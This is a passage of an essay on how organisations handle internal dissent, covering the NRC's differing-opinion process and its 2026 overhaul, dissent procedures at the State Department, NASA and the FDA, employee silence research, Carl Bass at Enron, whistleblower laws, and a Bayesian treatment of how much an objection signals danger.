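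The panel is fairly independent, but the head of the office being challenged decides whether that office was wrong. Filing a differing professional opinion (DPO) also doesn't suspend the decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* describes a reactor whose licence let it run for up to 10 days with one emergency generator out of action. After one was badly damaged, the NRC allowed up to 62 days, and staff filed DPOs against the approval. At 135 business days, or 27 weeks, a DPO would take about three times as long as the permission lasted.

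### What the filings achieved

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) filed by its staff between 2004 and 2014. Managers had decided 24 of them, and one filer had withdrawn. *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), an NRC report to Congress, covers 63 DPOs since 2008. Filers appealed in 25 cases, and one appeal changed the outcome.

Only one of the 25 appeals succeeded, but that count leaves out people who got what they wanted from the first decision and had no reason to appeal. If all 38 filers who didn't appeal were satisfied, 39 of the 63 filings (62%) succeeded. If none of them were, only one did (under 2%). The true rate must be between these figures, because some filers will have won something and others will have given up.

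It's hard to find a DPO that clearly changed a requirement for reactor owners. The best-documented partial success involves steam generators, in which thousands of thin tubes carry hot radioactive water from the reactor. If tubes break, radioactive material can escape without passing through the containment building. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer in the NRC's research office, challenged the agency's rules on how damaged a tube could be before the owner had to repair it.

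After the staff's first answer, Hopenfeld told the Executive Director that none of his issues had been resolved (Hopenfeld, 1999, *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity Issues*). The following July, the director asked the agency's outside experts to serve as the review panel, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity*. The panel, which reported in February 2001, also considered another employee's concern about tubes vibrating after a steam pipe breaks, according to Travers's memo, *Differing Professional Opinion on Steam Generator Tube Integrity Issues*.

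In May 2001 the NRC staff added items from Hopenfeld's DPO to their action plan on steam generators. That autumn, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NRC Action Plan to Address the Differing Professional Opinion Issues* (2001) assessed whether the plan answered the outside experts' recommendations. The DPO therefore changed what the staff had to investigate. But an action plan doesn't bind reactor owners, and the staff had drawn up the original plan six months before adding the items, to combine their existing work on the tubes. The DPO easily passes the first two tests of influence. On the third, it was probably necessary for the added items but not for the plan as a whole.

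### Are employees afraid to use it?

When the NRC surveyed its whole staff about the DPO process in 1994, 25% thought the climate for using it was favourable and 40% didn't. Some said that filing a DPO was "suicidal to your career". According to an internal study of reprisals, which the agency released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, but there had been no significant improvement since 2009.

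Employees were much warier of the formal channels. In 2015 about a third thought that using them would damage a career, and about half didn't know whether it would. About 62% said they would still be willing to use them. Of the roughly 15% who wouldn't, 82% gave fear of the consequences as a reason. Lochbaum (2015) pointed out in *Chillin' at the NRC*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that in 2012 only a slight majority of the staff thought the DPO programme was effective.

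The evidence on whether people were right to be afraid is mixed. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower performance ratings right after a non-concurrence, but couldn't establish that the objection was the cause. The NRC got much more positive results when it surveyed the 12 DPO filers who still worked there. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, seven thought the process had improved the final decision, and six had received awards. However, the survey didn't include anyone who had left the agency because of the experience.

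The reprisal study also used anonymous surveys, in which many filers believed they had suffered for objecting, for example by losing work or being passed over. The NRC blacked out the exact numbers because so few people replied that readers might have identified them. It concluded that the data didn't show reprisals to be pervasive.

Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same study. Three years earlier he had compared the NRC with Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant that the agency kept shut until 2004 because its owner hadn't done enough to repair its safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the formal channels. The questions differed, so the close match doesn't mean much. But Lochbaum was right that the NRC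 had forced plant owners to fix this kind of problem, and nobody was forcing the NRC to fix its own.

### The March 2026 revision

The pressure that did come was for speed. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC to make sure that a differing opinion affected decisions and schedules only in proportion to its importance for safety. A presidential order in May 2025 demanded broader reform to speed up nuclear projects. The NRC rolled out its new procedure in March 2026, with the targets reported in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026):

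| Channel | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 11–15 business days |
| DPO | Goal of 135 business days, often missed | 11–21 business days |

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now start by rating how much each objection matters for safety. Under the plan the NRC sent to Congress in July 2025, they record low-rated objections and close them with no further action, give medium-rated ones a further review, and move high-rated ones to other procedures, such as the one for urgent safety problems. The plan also abolished appeals. Under the new procedure, the NRC checks whether it has dealt with the same issue before, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish a case.

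Mike King, the NRC's Executive Director, told Nuclear News that the old process was slow and that many of the issues weren't very important for safety. He said the reviews would be just as thorough. In two trials with non-concurrences, the NRC finished in an average of 7.5 business days.

Former officials have made similar complaints. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), a report for a group that promotes new reactors, drew on a workshop and interviews with former NRC staff, including five commissioners. Participants said that differing professional opinions could take years to resolve and pull experts away from more important work. Some filers, they said, only wanted the agency to record their view, which shouldn't take 135 days. Yet they wanted to keep the process, and one "shuddered" to think what would happen without it.

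A faster reply can also help the dissenter. An objection to a 62-day permission is much more useful if the reply comes in three weeks, when the permission may still be in force.

But the new procedure relies heavily on the first rating of how much an issue matters, which is often what people disagree about. NASA's booster managers didn't class the damage to Challenger's seals as an anomaly, so a similar screening there might well have closed Boisjoly's case within days. Under the old rules, the panel alone had 75 business days to write its report. Dedicated staff can work faster, but they can't always get test results or outside advice in three weeks. Both trials were of non-concurrences, so they show little about DPOs.

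It isn't clear that the problem is large enough to justify such a big change. King estimated that the two channels together are used in ten cases a year or fewer, at an agency that makes thousands of decisions.

Abolishing appeals is the hardest part to defend. The NRC argues that one changed outcome in 25 isn't worth the effort. But with so few cases, the long-run success rate could plausibly be as high as 20%, and the NRC had fewer than two appeals a year to handle. If the one success prevented a serious accident, it justified the effort spent on all the others. Appeals also moved the decision out of the office that had first made it, and the head of that office knew that someone more senior might read the file. The NRC could have kept appeals for medium-rated issues, or at least let filers contest the rating, without losing much speed.

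### Taking an objection to the top

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to foreign policy without going through their superiors. Messages are confidential and go to the Policy Planning Staff, which works directly for the Secretary of State and is supposed to reply with reasons, normally within 60 working days. The policy can continue in the meantime.

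In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a telegram from 20 American officials protesting their government's silence while Pakistan's army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon was using Pakistan as a go-between with China and didn't change course, so the telegram did nothing for those civilians. Blood lost his post, and the telegram is now a well-known historical record.

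The effect of a message from the US embassy in Kabul is harder to judge, but there is little sign that it changed much. On 13 July 2021, the message's 23 signatories, all embassy staff, warned that the Afghan government might soon collapse and urged the State Department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked with the United States. The White House announced an evacuation programme the next day, but officials must have planned it before the message arrived. The Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, said he had read the message and replied. The diplomats were right about the danger, and Kabul fell on 15 August.

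NASA created its dissent procedure after the Columbia accident. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or make a *formal dissent*. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint paper setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The paper goes to the next level of both management and the separate technical authority. The dissenter can appeal all the way to the head of NASA. A project manager can carry on in the meantime, but has to tell the next level up.

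The joint paper is clever because it makes both sides separate what they dispute from what they accept. It might have helped on the night before Challenger's launch, when nobody compared flights with seal damage to flights without it.

The new independence was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. The two men recorded their objections but didn't take them further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, but one safe flight doesn't show who was right about the risk.

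Scolese and O'Connor didn't stop the launch, but Griffin knew what they thought when he made the decision, whereas the officials who launched Challenger hadn't heard about Thiokol's objections. Appeal routes don't help, however, when people keep their objections to themselves, as some managers did when they held back from challenging Boeing over Starliner.

### Printing the disagreement next to the decision

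Some agencies include dissent in the official account of a decision. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a new medicine, doctors, statisticians and other specialists each review the evidence, and a senior official may overrule them. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the approval file to include a summary of important disagreements inside the agency and how officials resolved them. Managers can't alter a scientist's finished review. If the medicine has a new active ingredient, the FDA must publish the file within 30 days of approving the medicine.

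The rule worked as intended with eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. FDA reviewers thought the evidence from a trial of 12 patients was too weak. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, decided to approve it anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior official under her, appealed. After an internal board examined the dispute, the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, let Woodcock's decision stand, and the agency approved the drug in September 2016.

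Unger lost, but the FDA published the arguments on both sides. Doctors and insurers could read why the agency's own reviewers doubted the drug, and didn't have to take the approval as proof that it worked. The law covers approvals, so a reviewer who thinks the FDA has wrongly rejected a useful drug doesn't get the same public record.

American intelligence agencies have long recorded dissents in their joint reports, called National Intelligence Estimates. An October 2002 estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, saying the evidence didn't make a compelling case. The Energy Department, which had the government's best experts on uranium enrichment, thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for enrichment, but it still agreed with the main conclusion on other grounds.

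The full classified estimate included these objections, but the public version, released a few days later, said only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, without identifying the Energy Department's experts. Congress authorised the war within two weeks of the estimate. After the invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes had been for rockets. The dissenters were right on those points, although the State Department's bureau had gone along with the mistaken view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

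The dissents didn't alter the decision to go to war, but they made a difference afterwards. Without them, officials could have said that every expert had made the same honest mistake. The Senate Intelligence Committee used them in its 2004 report on what went wrong. That year Congress passed a law requiring the new Director of National Intelligence to bring differences of judgement to policymakers' attention. In 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards that requires analysts to explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The failure to find the weapons would probably have led to reform anyway, but the dissents helped show what needed fixing.

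Later reports have been more open about disagreement. In a 2021 summary on the origins of COVID-19, for example, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection with low confidence, while one agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence.

### Which features matter most?

| Channel | Who reviews the objection? | Can it delay the decision? | Is the record public? | Result in the cases above |
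|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | A manager in the same chain | Yes, normally | If the filer and managers agree | One objector apparently satisfied, another not |
| NRC DPO, before 2026 | A panel, usually of NRC experts, advises, but the office head decides | No | If the filer and managers agree | Changed a work plan |
| State Department | The Secretary's planning staff | No | Only through leaks or later release | No clear change in policy |
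| NASA | Managers and a separate technical chain | Only if managers wait | Usually not | Launch went ahead with the objection known |
| Drug approvals | Senior officials, with a board for some appeals | Not by itself | Yes, for new active ingredients | Approval stood, with the reasons public |
| Intelligence estimates | Nobody; both views appear | No | Usually secret at first | No effect on the war, some on later standards |

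The power to delay is probably the most valuable feature of a dissent channel for someone who wants to change a decision. A Supreme Court justice has the most bargaining power while a colleague writing an opinion still needs a vote, and an NRC employee is in a similar position while a document awaits signature. The manager can issue the document sooner by making a reasonable change, whereas making the same change after release means admitting a mistake. But an employee could misuse a long or automatic delay to block anything they disliked, so the delay needs a limit.

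A deadline has to suit the decision. Sixty working days is reasonable for an argument about long-term policy but too long for one about an evacuation. It's better to base the deadline on when the harm could happen than on how important a manager thinks the issue is, because people usually find it much easier to agree on the date.

An independent reviewer helps less than one might expect if the reviewer can only advise. Under the NRC's old rules, the head of the office could reject an objection even when a panel fully agreed with the filer. The head did have to give reasons, though, and rejecting a panel's findings in writing takes some courage. A duty to answer is weaker without such a panel, because the official who replies can simply restate the policy. All the channels that send an objection to someone for a decision include some duty to answer, so that duty can't explain why their results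 differ.

Publishing a dissent does little to change the immediate decision, but it helps people who come later a lot. However, Blinken resisted giving Congress the Kabul message partly because diplomats might stop writing frankly if they expected politicians to read it. The NRC compromises by asking filers whether they want their dissent published, which protects those who are nervous but also lets managers refuse. The FDA's rule is stronger because managers can't keep a disagreement out of the file, and reviewers know from the start that their work may become public. For safety decisions, an agency could automatically publish the technical argument without the dissenter's name, although colleagues in a small team would still guess who it was.

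## When do firms act on employees' objections?

Firms probably act most readily on an objection while they still need the objector's work or signature, though this rests more on theory than on data. Employees never raise many of their objections with anyone who could act on them. Private firms also seldom publish records like the NRC's, so researchers have to rely on interviews, experiments with managers, and data from hotlines and fraud cases.

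### Why employees keep quiet

*Organisational silence* means that people across an organisation keep their concerns from those above them. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses.

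That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because almost anyone with a few years in a job can remember one such occasion. About half of the interviewees said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Recruitment may also have attracted people with a story to tell, because the researchers told the part-time business students they recruited that the study was about when people speak up.

The reason people gave most often was fear that others would see them as complainers or troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. The hardest subject to raise was the performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). A safety objection often involves both, since calling a design unsafe implies that whoever approved it made a mistake.

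Employees also tend to think speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*. It cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Employees can take rules about speaking up for granted without ever having seen anyone punished for breaking them. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied such rules, including that you need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem and that you don't go over your boss's head. Across four studies, these beliefs were common and helped to predict who stayed silent. The rule about data is bad for safety. Boisjoly might have kept quiet about Challenger's seals if he had followed it.

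### Are they right to worry?

Managers seem to penalize employees who challenge them. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, distinguished challenging voice, which tries to change an accepted policy or practice, from supportive voice, which defends one. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less. One of the three studies covered managers and their supervisors at 281 restaurants, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*. The challengers at the restaurants may have been worse at their jobs, but the other two studies were experiments, which makes that explanation less likely.

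More recent experiments had a similar result. NC State's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) randomly assigned each participant one of six descriptions of an employee. Participants were less willing to give power to an employee who raised challenges and more willing to give it to a supportive one. They knew the employee only from a description, so a manager who has known an engineer for ten years may be more forgiving.

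*Agency to Implement Voice* (Burris, 2022) acknowledges other research in which employees who speak up get better ratings. Both findings can be true if most suggestions at work are helpful and threaten nobody. An objection that would delay a product is clearly a challenge, so the less favourable results are more relevant here. Managers might be more receptive to an objection presented as a defence of a rule the firm already has. Thiokol's engineers, for instance, could have pointed out that NASA normally required proof that a motor was ready to fly.

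### When the manager needs the objector

Employees can influence a decision without saying anything if the manager knows they will have to carry it out. Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar model this in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009). In the model, a decision-maker sees some evidence and chooses between two projects, and an implementer then carries out the chosen one. Each personally prefers one of the projects. A project succeeds only if it suits the circumstances and the implementer puts in enough effort.

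"Dissent" in this model means only that the two people prefer different projects. The implementer doesn't have to object aloud, or be right.

A manager whose team shares his preference can choose his favourite project against the evidence, because the team will still work fairly hard on it. If the team and the evidence both favour the other project, a manager who insists on his favourite will have a reluctant team working on what is probably the wrong project, so he has more reason to follow the evidence. The disadvantage of a team that disagrees with him is that it works half-heartedly on the right project when the evidence supports his favourite.

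A small example shows the size of each effect. Suppose the evidence points to plan A half the time and plan B half the time, and is right 70% of the time. The manager values success with A at 3 and success with B at 1. The team values success at 1 with the plan it prefers and at 0.4 with the other. Let *p* be the chance that the chosen plan is the right one, and *b* the value the team puts on its success. The team chooses its effort *e*, between 0 and 1, to maximise

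*pbe* − *e*²/2

The second term is the cost of effort. The best choice is *e* = *pb*, so the plan succeeds with probability *p* × *e* = *p*²*b*.

Now suppose the evidence points to B. If the team prefers A, as the manager does:

- Plan A succeeds with probability 0.3² × 1 = 0.09, which is worth 3 × 0.09 = 0.27 to the manager.
- Plan B succeeds with probability 0.7² × 0.4 = 0.196, which is worth 0.196 to him.

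The manager picks A, although B is more than twice as likely to succeed. If the team prefers B instead, A is worth 0.108 to him and B is worth 0.49, so he picks B. The table gives his choice and the chance of success in every case.

| | Team prefers A, like the manager | Team prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence points to A | Picks A, 49% | Picks A, 20% |
| Evidence points to B | Picks A, 9% | Picks B, 49% |
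| Average success | 29% | 34% |

The gain from 29% to 34% is fragile because, with these preferences, an opposed team helps only if the evidence is right between about 61% and 73% of the time. Following less reliable evidence isn't worth the lost effort, and even a manager with a like-minded team follows evidence that is more reliable.

Disagreement helps more if only the manager can see the evidence. A like-minded team knows he would choose A regardless, so it learns nothing from his choice. It puts A's chances at 50%, works less hard, and succeeds 25% of the time. An opposed team knows he has good reason to follow the evidence, so it finds an order to carry out A believable, and its success rate stays at 34%.

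Landier, Sraer and Thesmar later looked for the effect in real companies with Julien Sauvagnat, in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2013). They counted a senior executive as independent if that person had joined the firm before its current chief executive took over. Firms with fewer such executives were less profitable and did worse for shareholders after large acquisitions. That fits the model, but poor performance may also lead a new chief executive to replace many executives.

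The model assumes that the manager needs more work from the implementer and can't easily replace them. On the night before Challenger's launch, the boosters were already on the pad, and Thiokol's managers needed nothing more from Boisjoly. An engineer who still has months of work to do on a product has more influence, even without threatening to leave. A firm can also remove the person who objects. OceanGate fired Lochridge, and Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, took Carl Bass off Enron matters after he objected to the company's accounting.

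### Carl Bass and Enron

Enron, an energy company in Houston, kept large debts off its books by placing them in separate entities. It went bankrupt in December 2001. Arthur Andersen was both its auditor and its consultant. Carl Bass was a partner in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions.

Bass began complaining about Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. In 2000 he questioned a plan to book a $50 million gain on a deal with the video chain Blockbuster. His most serious objections concerned the Raptors, entities that kept hundreds of millions of dollars of debt out of Enron's accounts. When two Raptors lost money, Enron wanted to use the others to cover the losses. Bass and a colleague concluded that this broke the requirement to report the entities separately,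 but Andersen's audit team went ahead without their support, according to trial testimony in Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*.

Andersen removed Bass from Enron work twice. Bass testified that the firm took him off the audit of an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because the client found him "too rule-oriented". The standards group removed him from all Enron matters after Enron complained again in March 2001. An Andersen executive's handwritten note read "Client sees need to replace Carl", according to Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*. Bass was puzzled that Enron knew he had given advice on the Raptors, since he had never complained to the company.

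The audit team also wrote memos falsely stating that Bass had supported parts of the Raptor accounting. It corrected them in the autumn of 2001, as Enron was collapsing.

Andersen had a specialist group to catch this kind of problem, and it did. But the audit team could approve the accounts without the group's agreement, and Andersen didn't want to lose a valuable client, so in the model's terms Bass was easy to replace.

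Some of the risks Bass had warned about did materialise, but his wider record is less clear. In 2008 the Texas accountancy board revoked his licence over Enron's 1997 and 1998 audits, in which Andersen had missed two other entities that were hiding debt. Administrative judges had recommended only a fine and a reprimand, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never disciplined him, according to CBS News' *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron*. An appeal court later rejected his claim that the board had broken the state's open-meetings law and sent his remaining claims back to a lower court, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas court rejects accountants' open meetings act claims*.

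### What Bass contributed to the law

President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002. Section 806 forbids public companies and their contractors to dismiss, demote, threaten or harass an employee for reporting suspected fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, and can go to court if the department hasn't ruled within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay. Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee to set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously.

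Bass had objected long before Enron failed. However, the whistleblower clause was already in a bill that Senator Patrick Leahy introduced on 12 March 2002, three weeks before a House committee released the documents about Bass. The Congressional Record's *Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act* entry shows that whistleblower groups had already written in support, and lists a memo on Enron's legal position towards whistleblowers. Enron had asked its outside lawyers about the risks of dismissing staff like Sherron Watkins, a vice-president who had reported accounting irregularities in August 2001. They replied that Texas law didn't protect corporate whistleblowers.

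On the second test, there is good evidence that lawmakers used Bass's experience. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (6 May 2002), gives the removal of an Andersen partner as one of four examples of how Enron and its advisers treated people who spoke up. But he very probably made no difference to whether the clause passed. Congress had closely copied it from a 2000 law protecting airline staff, and Watkins's case was better known. In June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted an even larger accounting fraud, and Congress passed the Act within weeks.

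Bass's removal had a clearer effect in 2014, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* whether section 806 protects people who work for a public company's contractors, such as its accountants. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that it does. She cited Andersen's retaliation against Bass, one of its partners, as part of the evidence of what Congress had wanted to stop. The Court did not need to decide whether Bass's accounting was correct.

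A rule on audit records comes closer to addressing Bass's complaint. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and writes their standards. In 2004 the board's Auditing Standard No. 3 required auditors to document disagreements about their final conclusions on significant matters, whether within the audit team or with "others consulted". Bass was one of those consulted, so a memo that recorded his objection as agreement would clearly violate the rule.

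American auditing standards had already let junior auditors put their disagreement on file since 1978. The 2004 rule made the record compulsory and covered outside advisers to the team. The drafters may have had Bass in mind, because the rule fits his case so well, but the fit doesn't prove it. Andersen staff had already made audit records an obvious target for reform by destroying Enron papers.

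### Do more complaints mean more wrongdoing?

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from over 1,000 listed US firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs telephone and web hotlines, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Stubben and Welch counted a system as more active if, among other things, more employees used it and gave more information in their reports.

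Firms with more active internal reporting systems faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and those they did face cost them less. Firms with hotline use one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements.

The number of reports a firm receives depends on how many problems it has and what share of them employees report. Suppose one firm has 100 problems a year and its employees report 10% of them, while another has 50 and its employees report 60%. The first firm gets 10 reports and the second gets 30, although the first has twice as many problems. A fall in complaints may therefore mean only that employees have become more afraid to report problems.

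The study can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run firm might both encourage reports and treat people decently, and would then get sued less even if it ignored every call. Stubben and Welch read heavy hotline use as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early, which is plausible. But many of the reports were about rule-breaking, such as theft, harassment or falsified accounts. A firm could handle those reports well and still respond badly to an engineer who thinks a lawful product is too dangerous.

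### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

When a firm doesn't correct a fraud itself, an employee sometimes exposes it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examines reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the SEC 6%.

Employees therefore revealed more frauds than the professionals did, but still fewer than one in five, even though some employees must have known in nearly every case. The sample contains only frauds that came to light, so it leaves out any that employees persuaded their managers to stop and any that nobody has discovered.

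The people who came forward often suffered for it. In the published version of the study, 82% of the employees whose names were known said their firm had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Those are the employees' own accounts, and whistleblowers who stayed anonymous may have done better. Still, the researchers concluded that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing", as quoted in Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010).

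The exception was employees who could file a *qui tam* suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over a fraud against it and keeps part of any money recovered. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards had increased frivolous suits, and argued for extending the rewards to corporate fraud in general.

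### Have whistleblower laws worked?

Section 806 disappointed many of the people it was meant to help. Law professor Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that employees won only 3.6% of the cases that the Department of Labor's investigators decided in the first three years. Some of the employees who lost had weak claims, and the figure leaves out people who settled. We also can't infer much from a low success rate about how many firms the law deterred from retaliating.

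Congress added rewards in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A whistleblower whose information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested the effect in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). They compared firms for which such rewards were largely new with firms already exposed to similar state laws, and estimated that the provision cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence than comparing fraud before and after 2010, because the financial crisis had changed much else. The estimate still depends on the groups being alike in other respects and on researchers' ability to detect hidden fraud.

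Protecting employees from hardship seems to matter, as well as rewarding them. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos used the fact that American states raise their unemployment benefits at different times. When benefits rose, losing a job cost employees less, and they filed more workplace safety complaints with OSHA. Few workers would expect higher benefits to make their workplace more dangerous, so the result suggests that some had already known about hazards and kept quiet for fear of losing their income.

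The details of these laws also affect whether people complain inside the firm first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which has a shorter deadline and smaller damages. That pushes cautious employees towards the SEC, much as *Ledbetter* pushed them towards the EEOC. The Court made Sarbanes-Oxley claims somewhat easier to win in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), ruling that employees don't have to prove their employer meant to retaliate.

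By contrast, a 2019 EU directive requires organisations with at least 50 staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. It protects people who report internally as well as those who go to the authorities. The directive and the American laws mostly protect reports of suspected lawbreaking, so an employee who objects to a risk that no law forbids, as many at AI developers do, may have no protection.

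## How much should a dissent count as evidence of danger?

A dissent should usually raise one's estimate of the danger, but how much depends on how often the same people object to safe decisions. If an engineer objects to every launch, another objection is not evidence of danger.

### A worked example

Suppose 5% of a firm's decisions are unsafe, and a reviewer objects to 60% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 2,000 decisions, 100 are unsafe, and she objects to 60 of those. She also objects to 190 of the 1,900 safe ones. So 60 of her 250 objections are correct, and an objection raises the probability of danger from 5% to 24%.

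Three-quarters of her objections are mistaken, even though she is a fairly good judge, because safe decisions are much more common than unsafe ones. A decision she objects to is still about ten times as likely to be unsafe as one she doesn't object to, but a manager who noticed how often she was wrong might stop listening.

To combine several people's views, it's easier to work with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of an objection if unsafe ÷ chance of an objection if safe)

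The odds of danger start at 1 to 19. One objection multiplies them by 60/10 = 6, which gives 6 to 19, or 24%. If a second, equally good reviewer objects independently, the odds become 36 to 19, or about 65%. If the second reviewer looks at the decision and doesn't object, the probability drops from 24% to 12%. It therefore helps to know how many people checked a decision and raised no concern.

Now suppose that the reviewers fear retaliation and object to only 15% of unsafe decisions and 1% of safe ones.

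| Out of 2,000 decisions | Open firm | Frightened firm |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to unsafe decisions | 60 | 15 |
| Objections to safe decisions | 190 | 19 |
| Unsafe decisions with no objection | 40 | 85 |
| Chance of danger after an objection | 24% | 44% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 2.3% | 4.3% |

Each objection is now stronger evidence, because people speak up only when they are very sure. But more than twice as many unsafe decisions go through without an objection. A manager who looked only at the objections would see few of them, find that nearly half were right, and might think the firm was handling dissent well.

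A second reviewer's silence is also much weaker evidence of safety in the frightened firm. It lowers the probability of danger only from 44% to 40%, so the lack of other complaints gives managers there little reason to discount a lone objector.

The probability of danger given an objection rises to 44% only if fear suppresses mistaken objections more than correct ones. If fear cut both by three-quarters, the probability would stay at 24%. Fear might even silence the best-informed people first, since senior engineers may have the most to lose, and objections would then be both rarer and less reliable.

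### Shared sources and personal sacrifice

Two objections imply a 65% chance of danger only if the reviewers reached their views independently. If both relied on the same faulty test report, or one persuaded the other, the second objection adds much less. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time and judges for herself otherwise, two objections imply only a 31% chance. The 23 diplomats who warned about Kabul all worked for one embassy, so their message was much weaker evidence than 23 independent warnings, though probably stronger than one.

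People also give extra weight to an objection when the objector risks a job to make it, or gives up equity, as some AI company staff have done. Such a person is unlikely to be complaining out of habit. The potential loss discourages people who don't believe their own objections, which makes the remaining objections better evidence. But an engineer who has misread the data takes the same risk as one who has read it correctly. Once it's clear that someone is sincere, a larger sacrifice adds almost no evidence, and it's more useful to look at the data or at the person's record on earlier decisions.

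### Do dissenting votes on interest rates predict the next decision?

Few organisations keep the records needed to replace the invented 60% and 10% with real figures. Central banks offer something similar, because many of them set interest rates by committee and publish the votes. Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that the votes of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee helped to predict later rate changes, even after allowing for what financial markets already expected. The measure she used is called the skew:

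skew = average rate the members voted for − rate the committee set

If six of nine members vote for 3.75% and three for 4%, the skew is about +0.08 percentage points, and a rise becomes more likely.

In *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2010) found that minority votes gave the correct signal in 54% of cases in Britain and the United States, 64% in Poland, 67% in Hungary, 71% in the Czech Republic and 80% in Sweden. In a later version of the paper, Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012) explain that when at least a quarter of the members dissent and the rate doesn't change, they count the signal as correct if the rate moves in the dissenters' preferred direction at the next meeting.

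A score of 54% is much better than random guessing. The Bank of England left its rate unchanged at 69% of meetings, so someone guessing a rise or a cut at random would usually have been wrong.

Lone dissenters were less reliable than larger minorities. When Ian McCafferty kept voting alone for an interest rate rise, the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics thought it almost meaningless to speculate about the number of votes, according to City A.M.'s *One chart showing why it doesn't really matter*.

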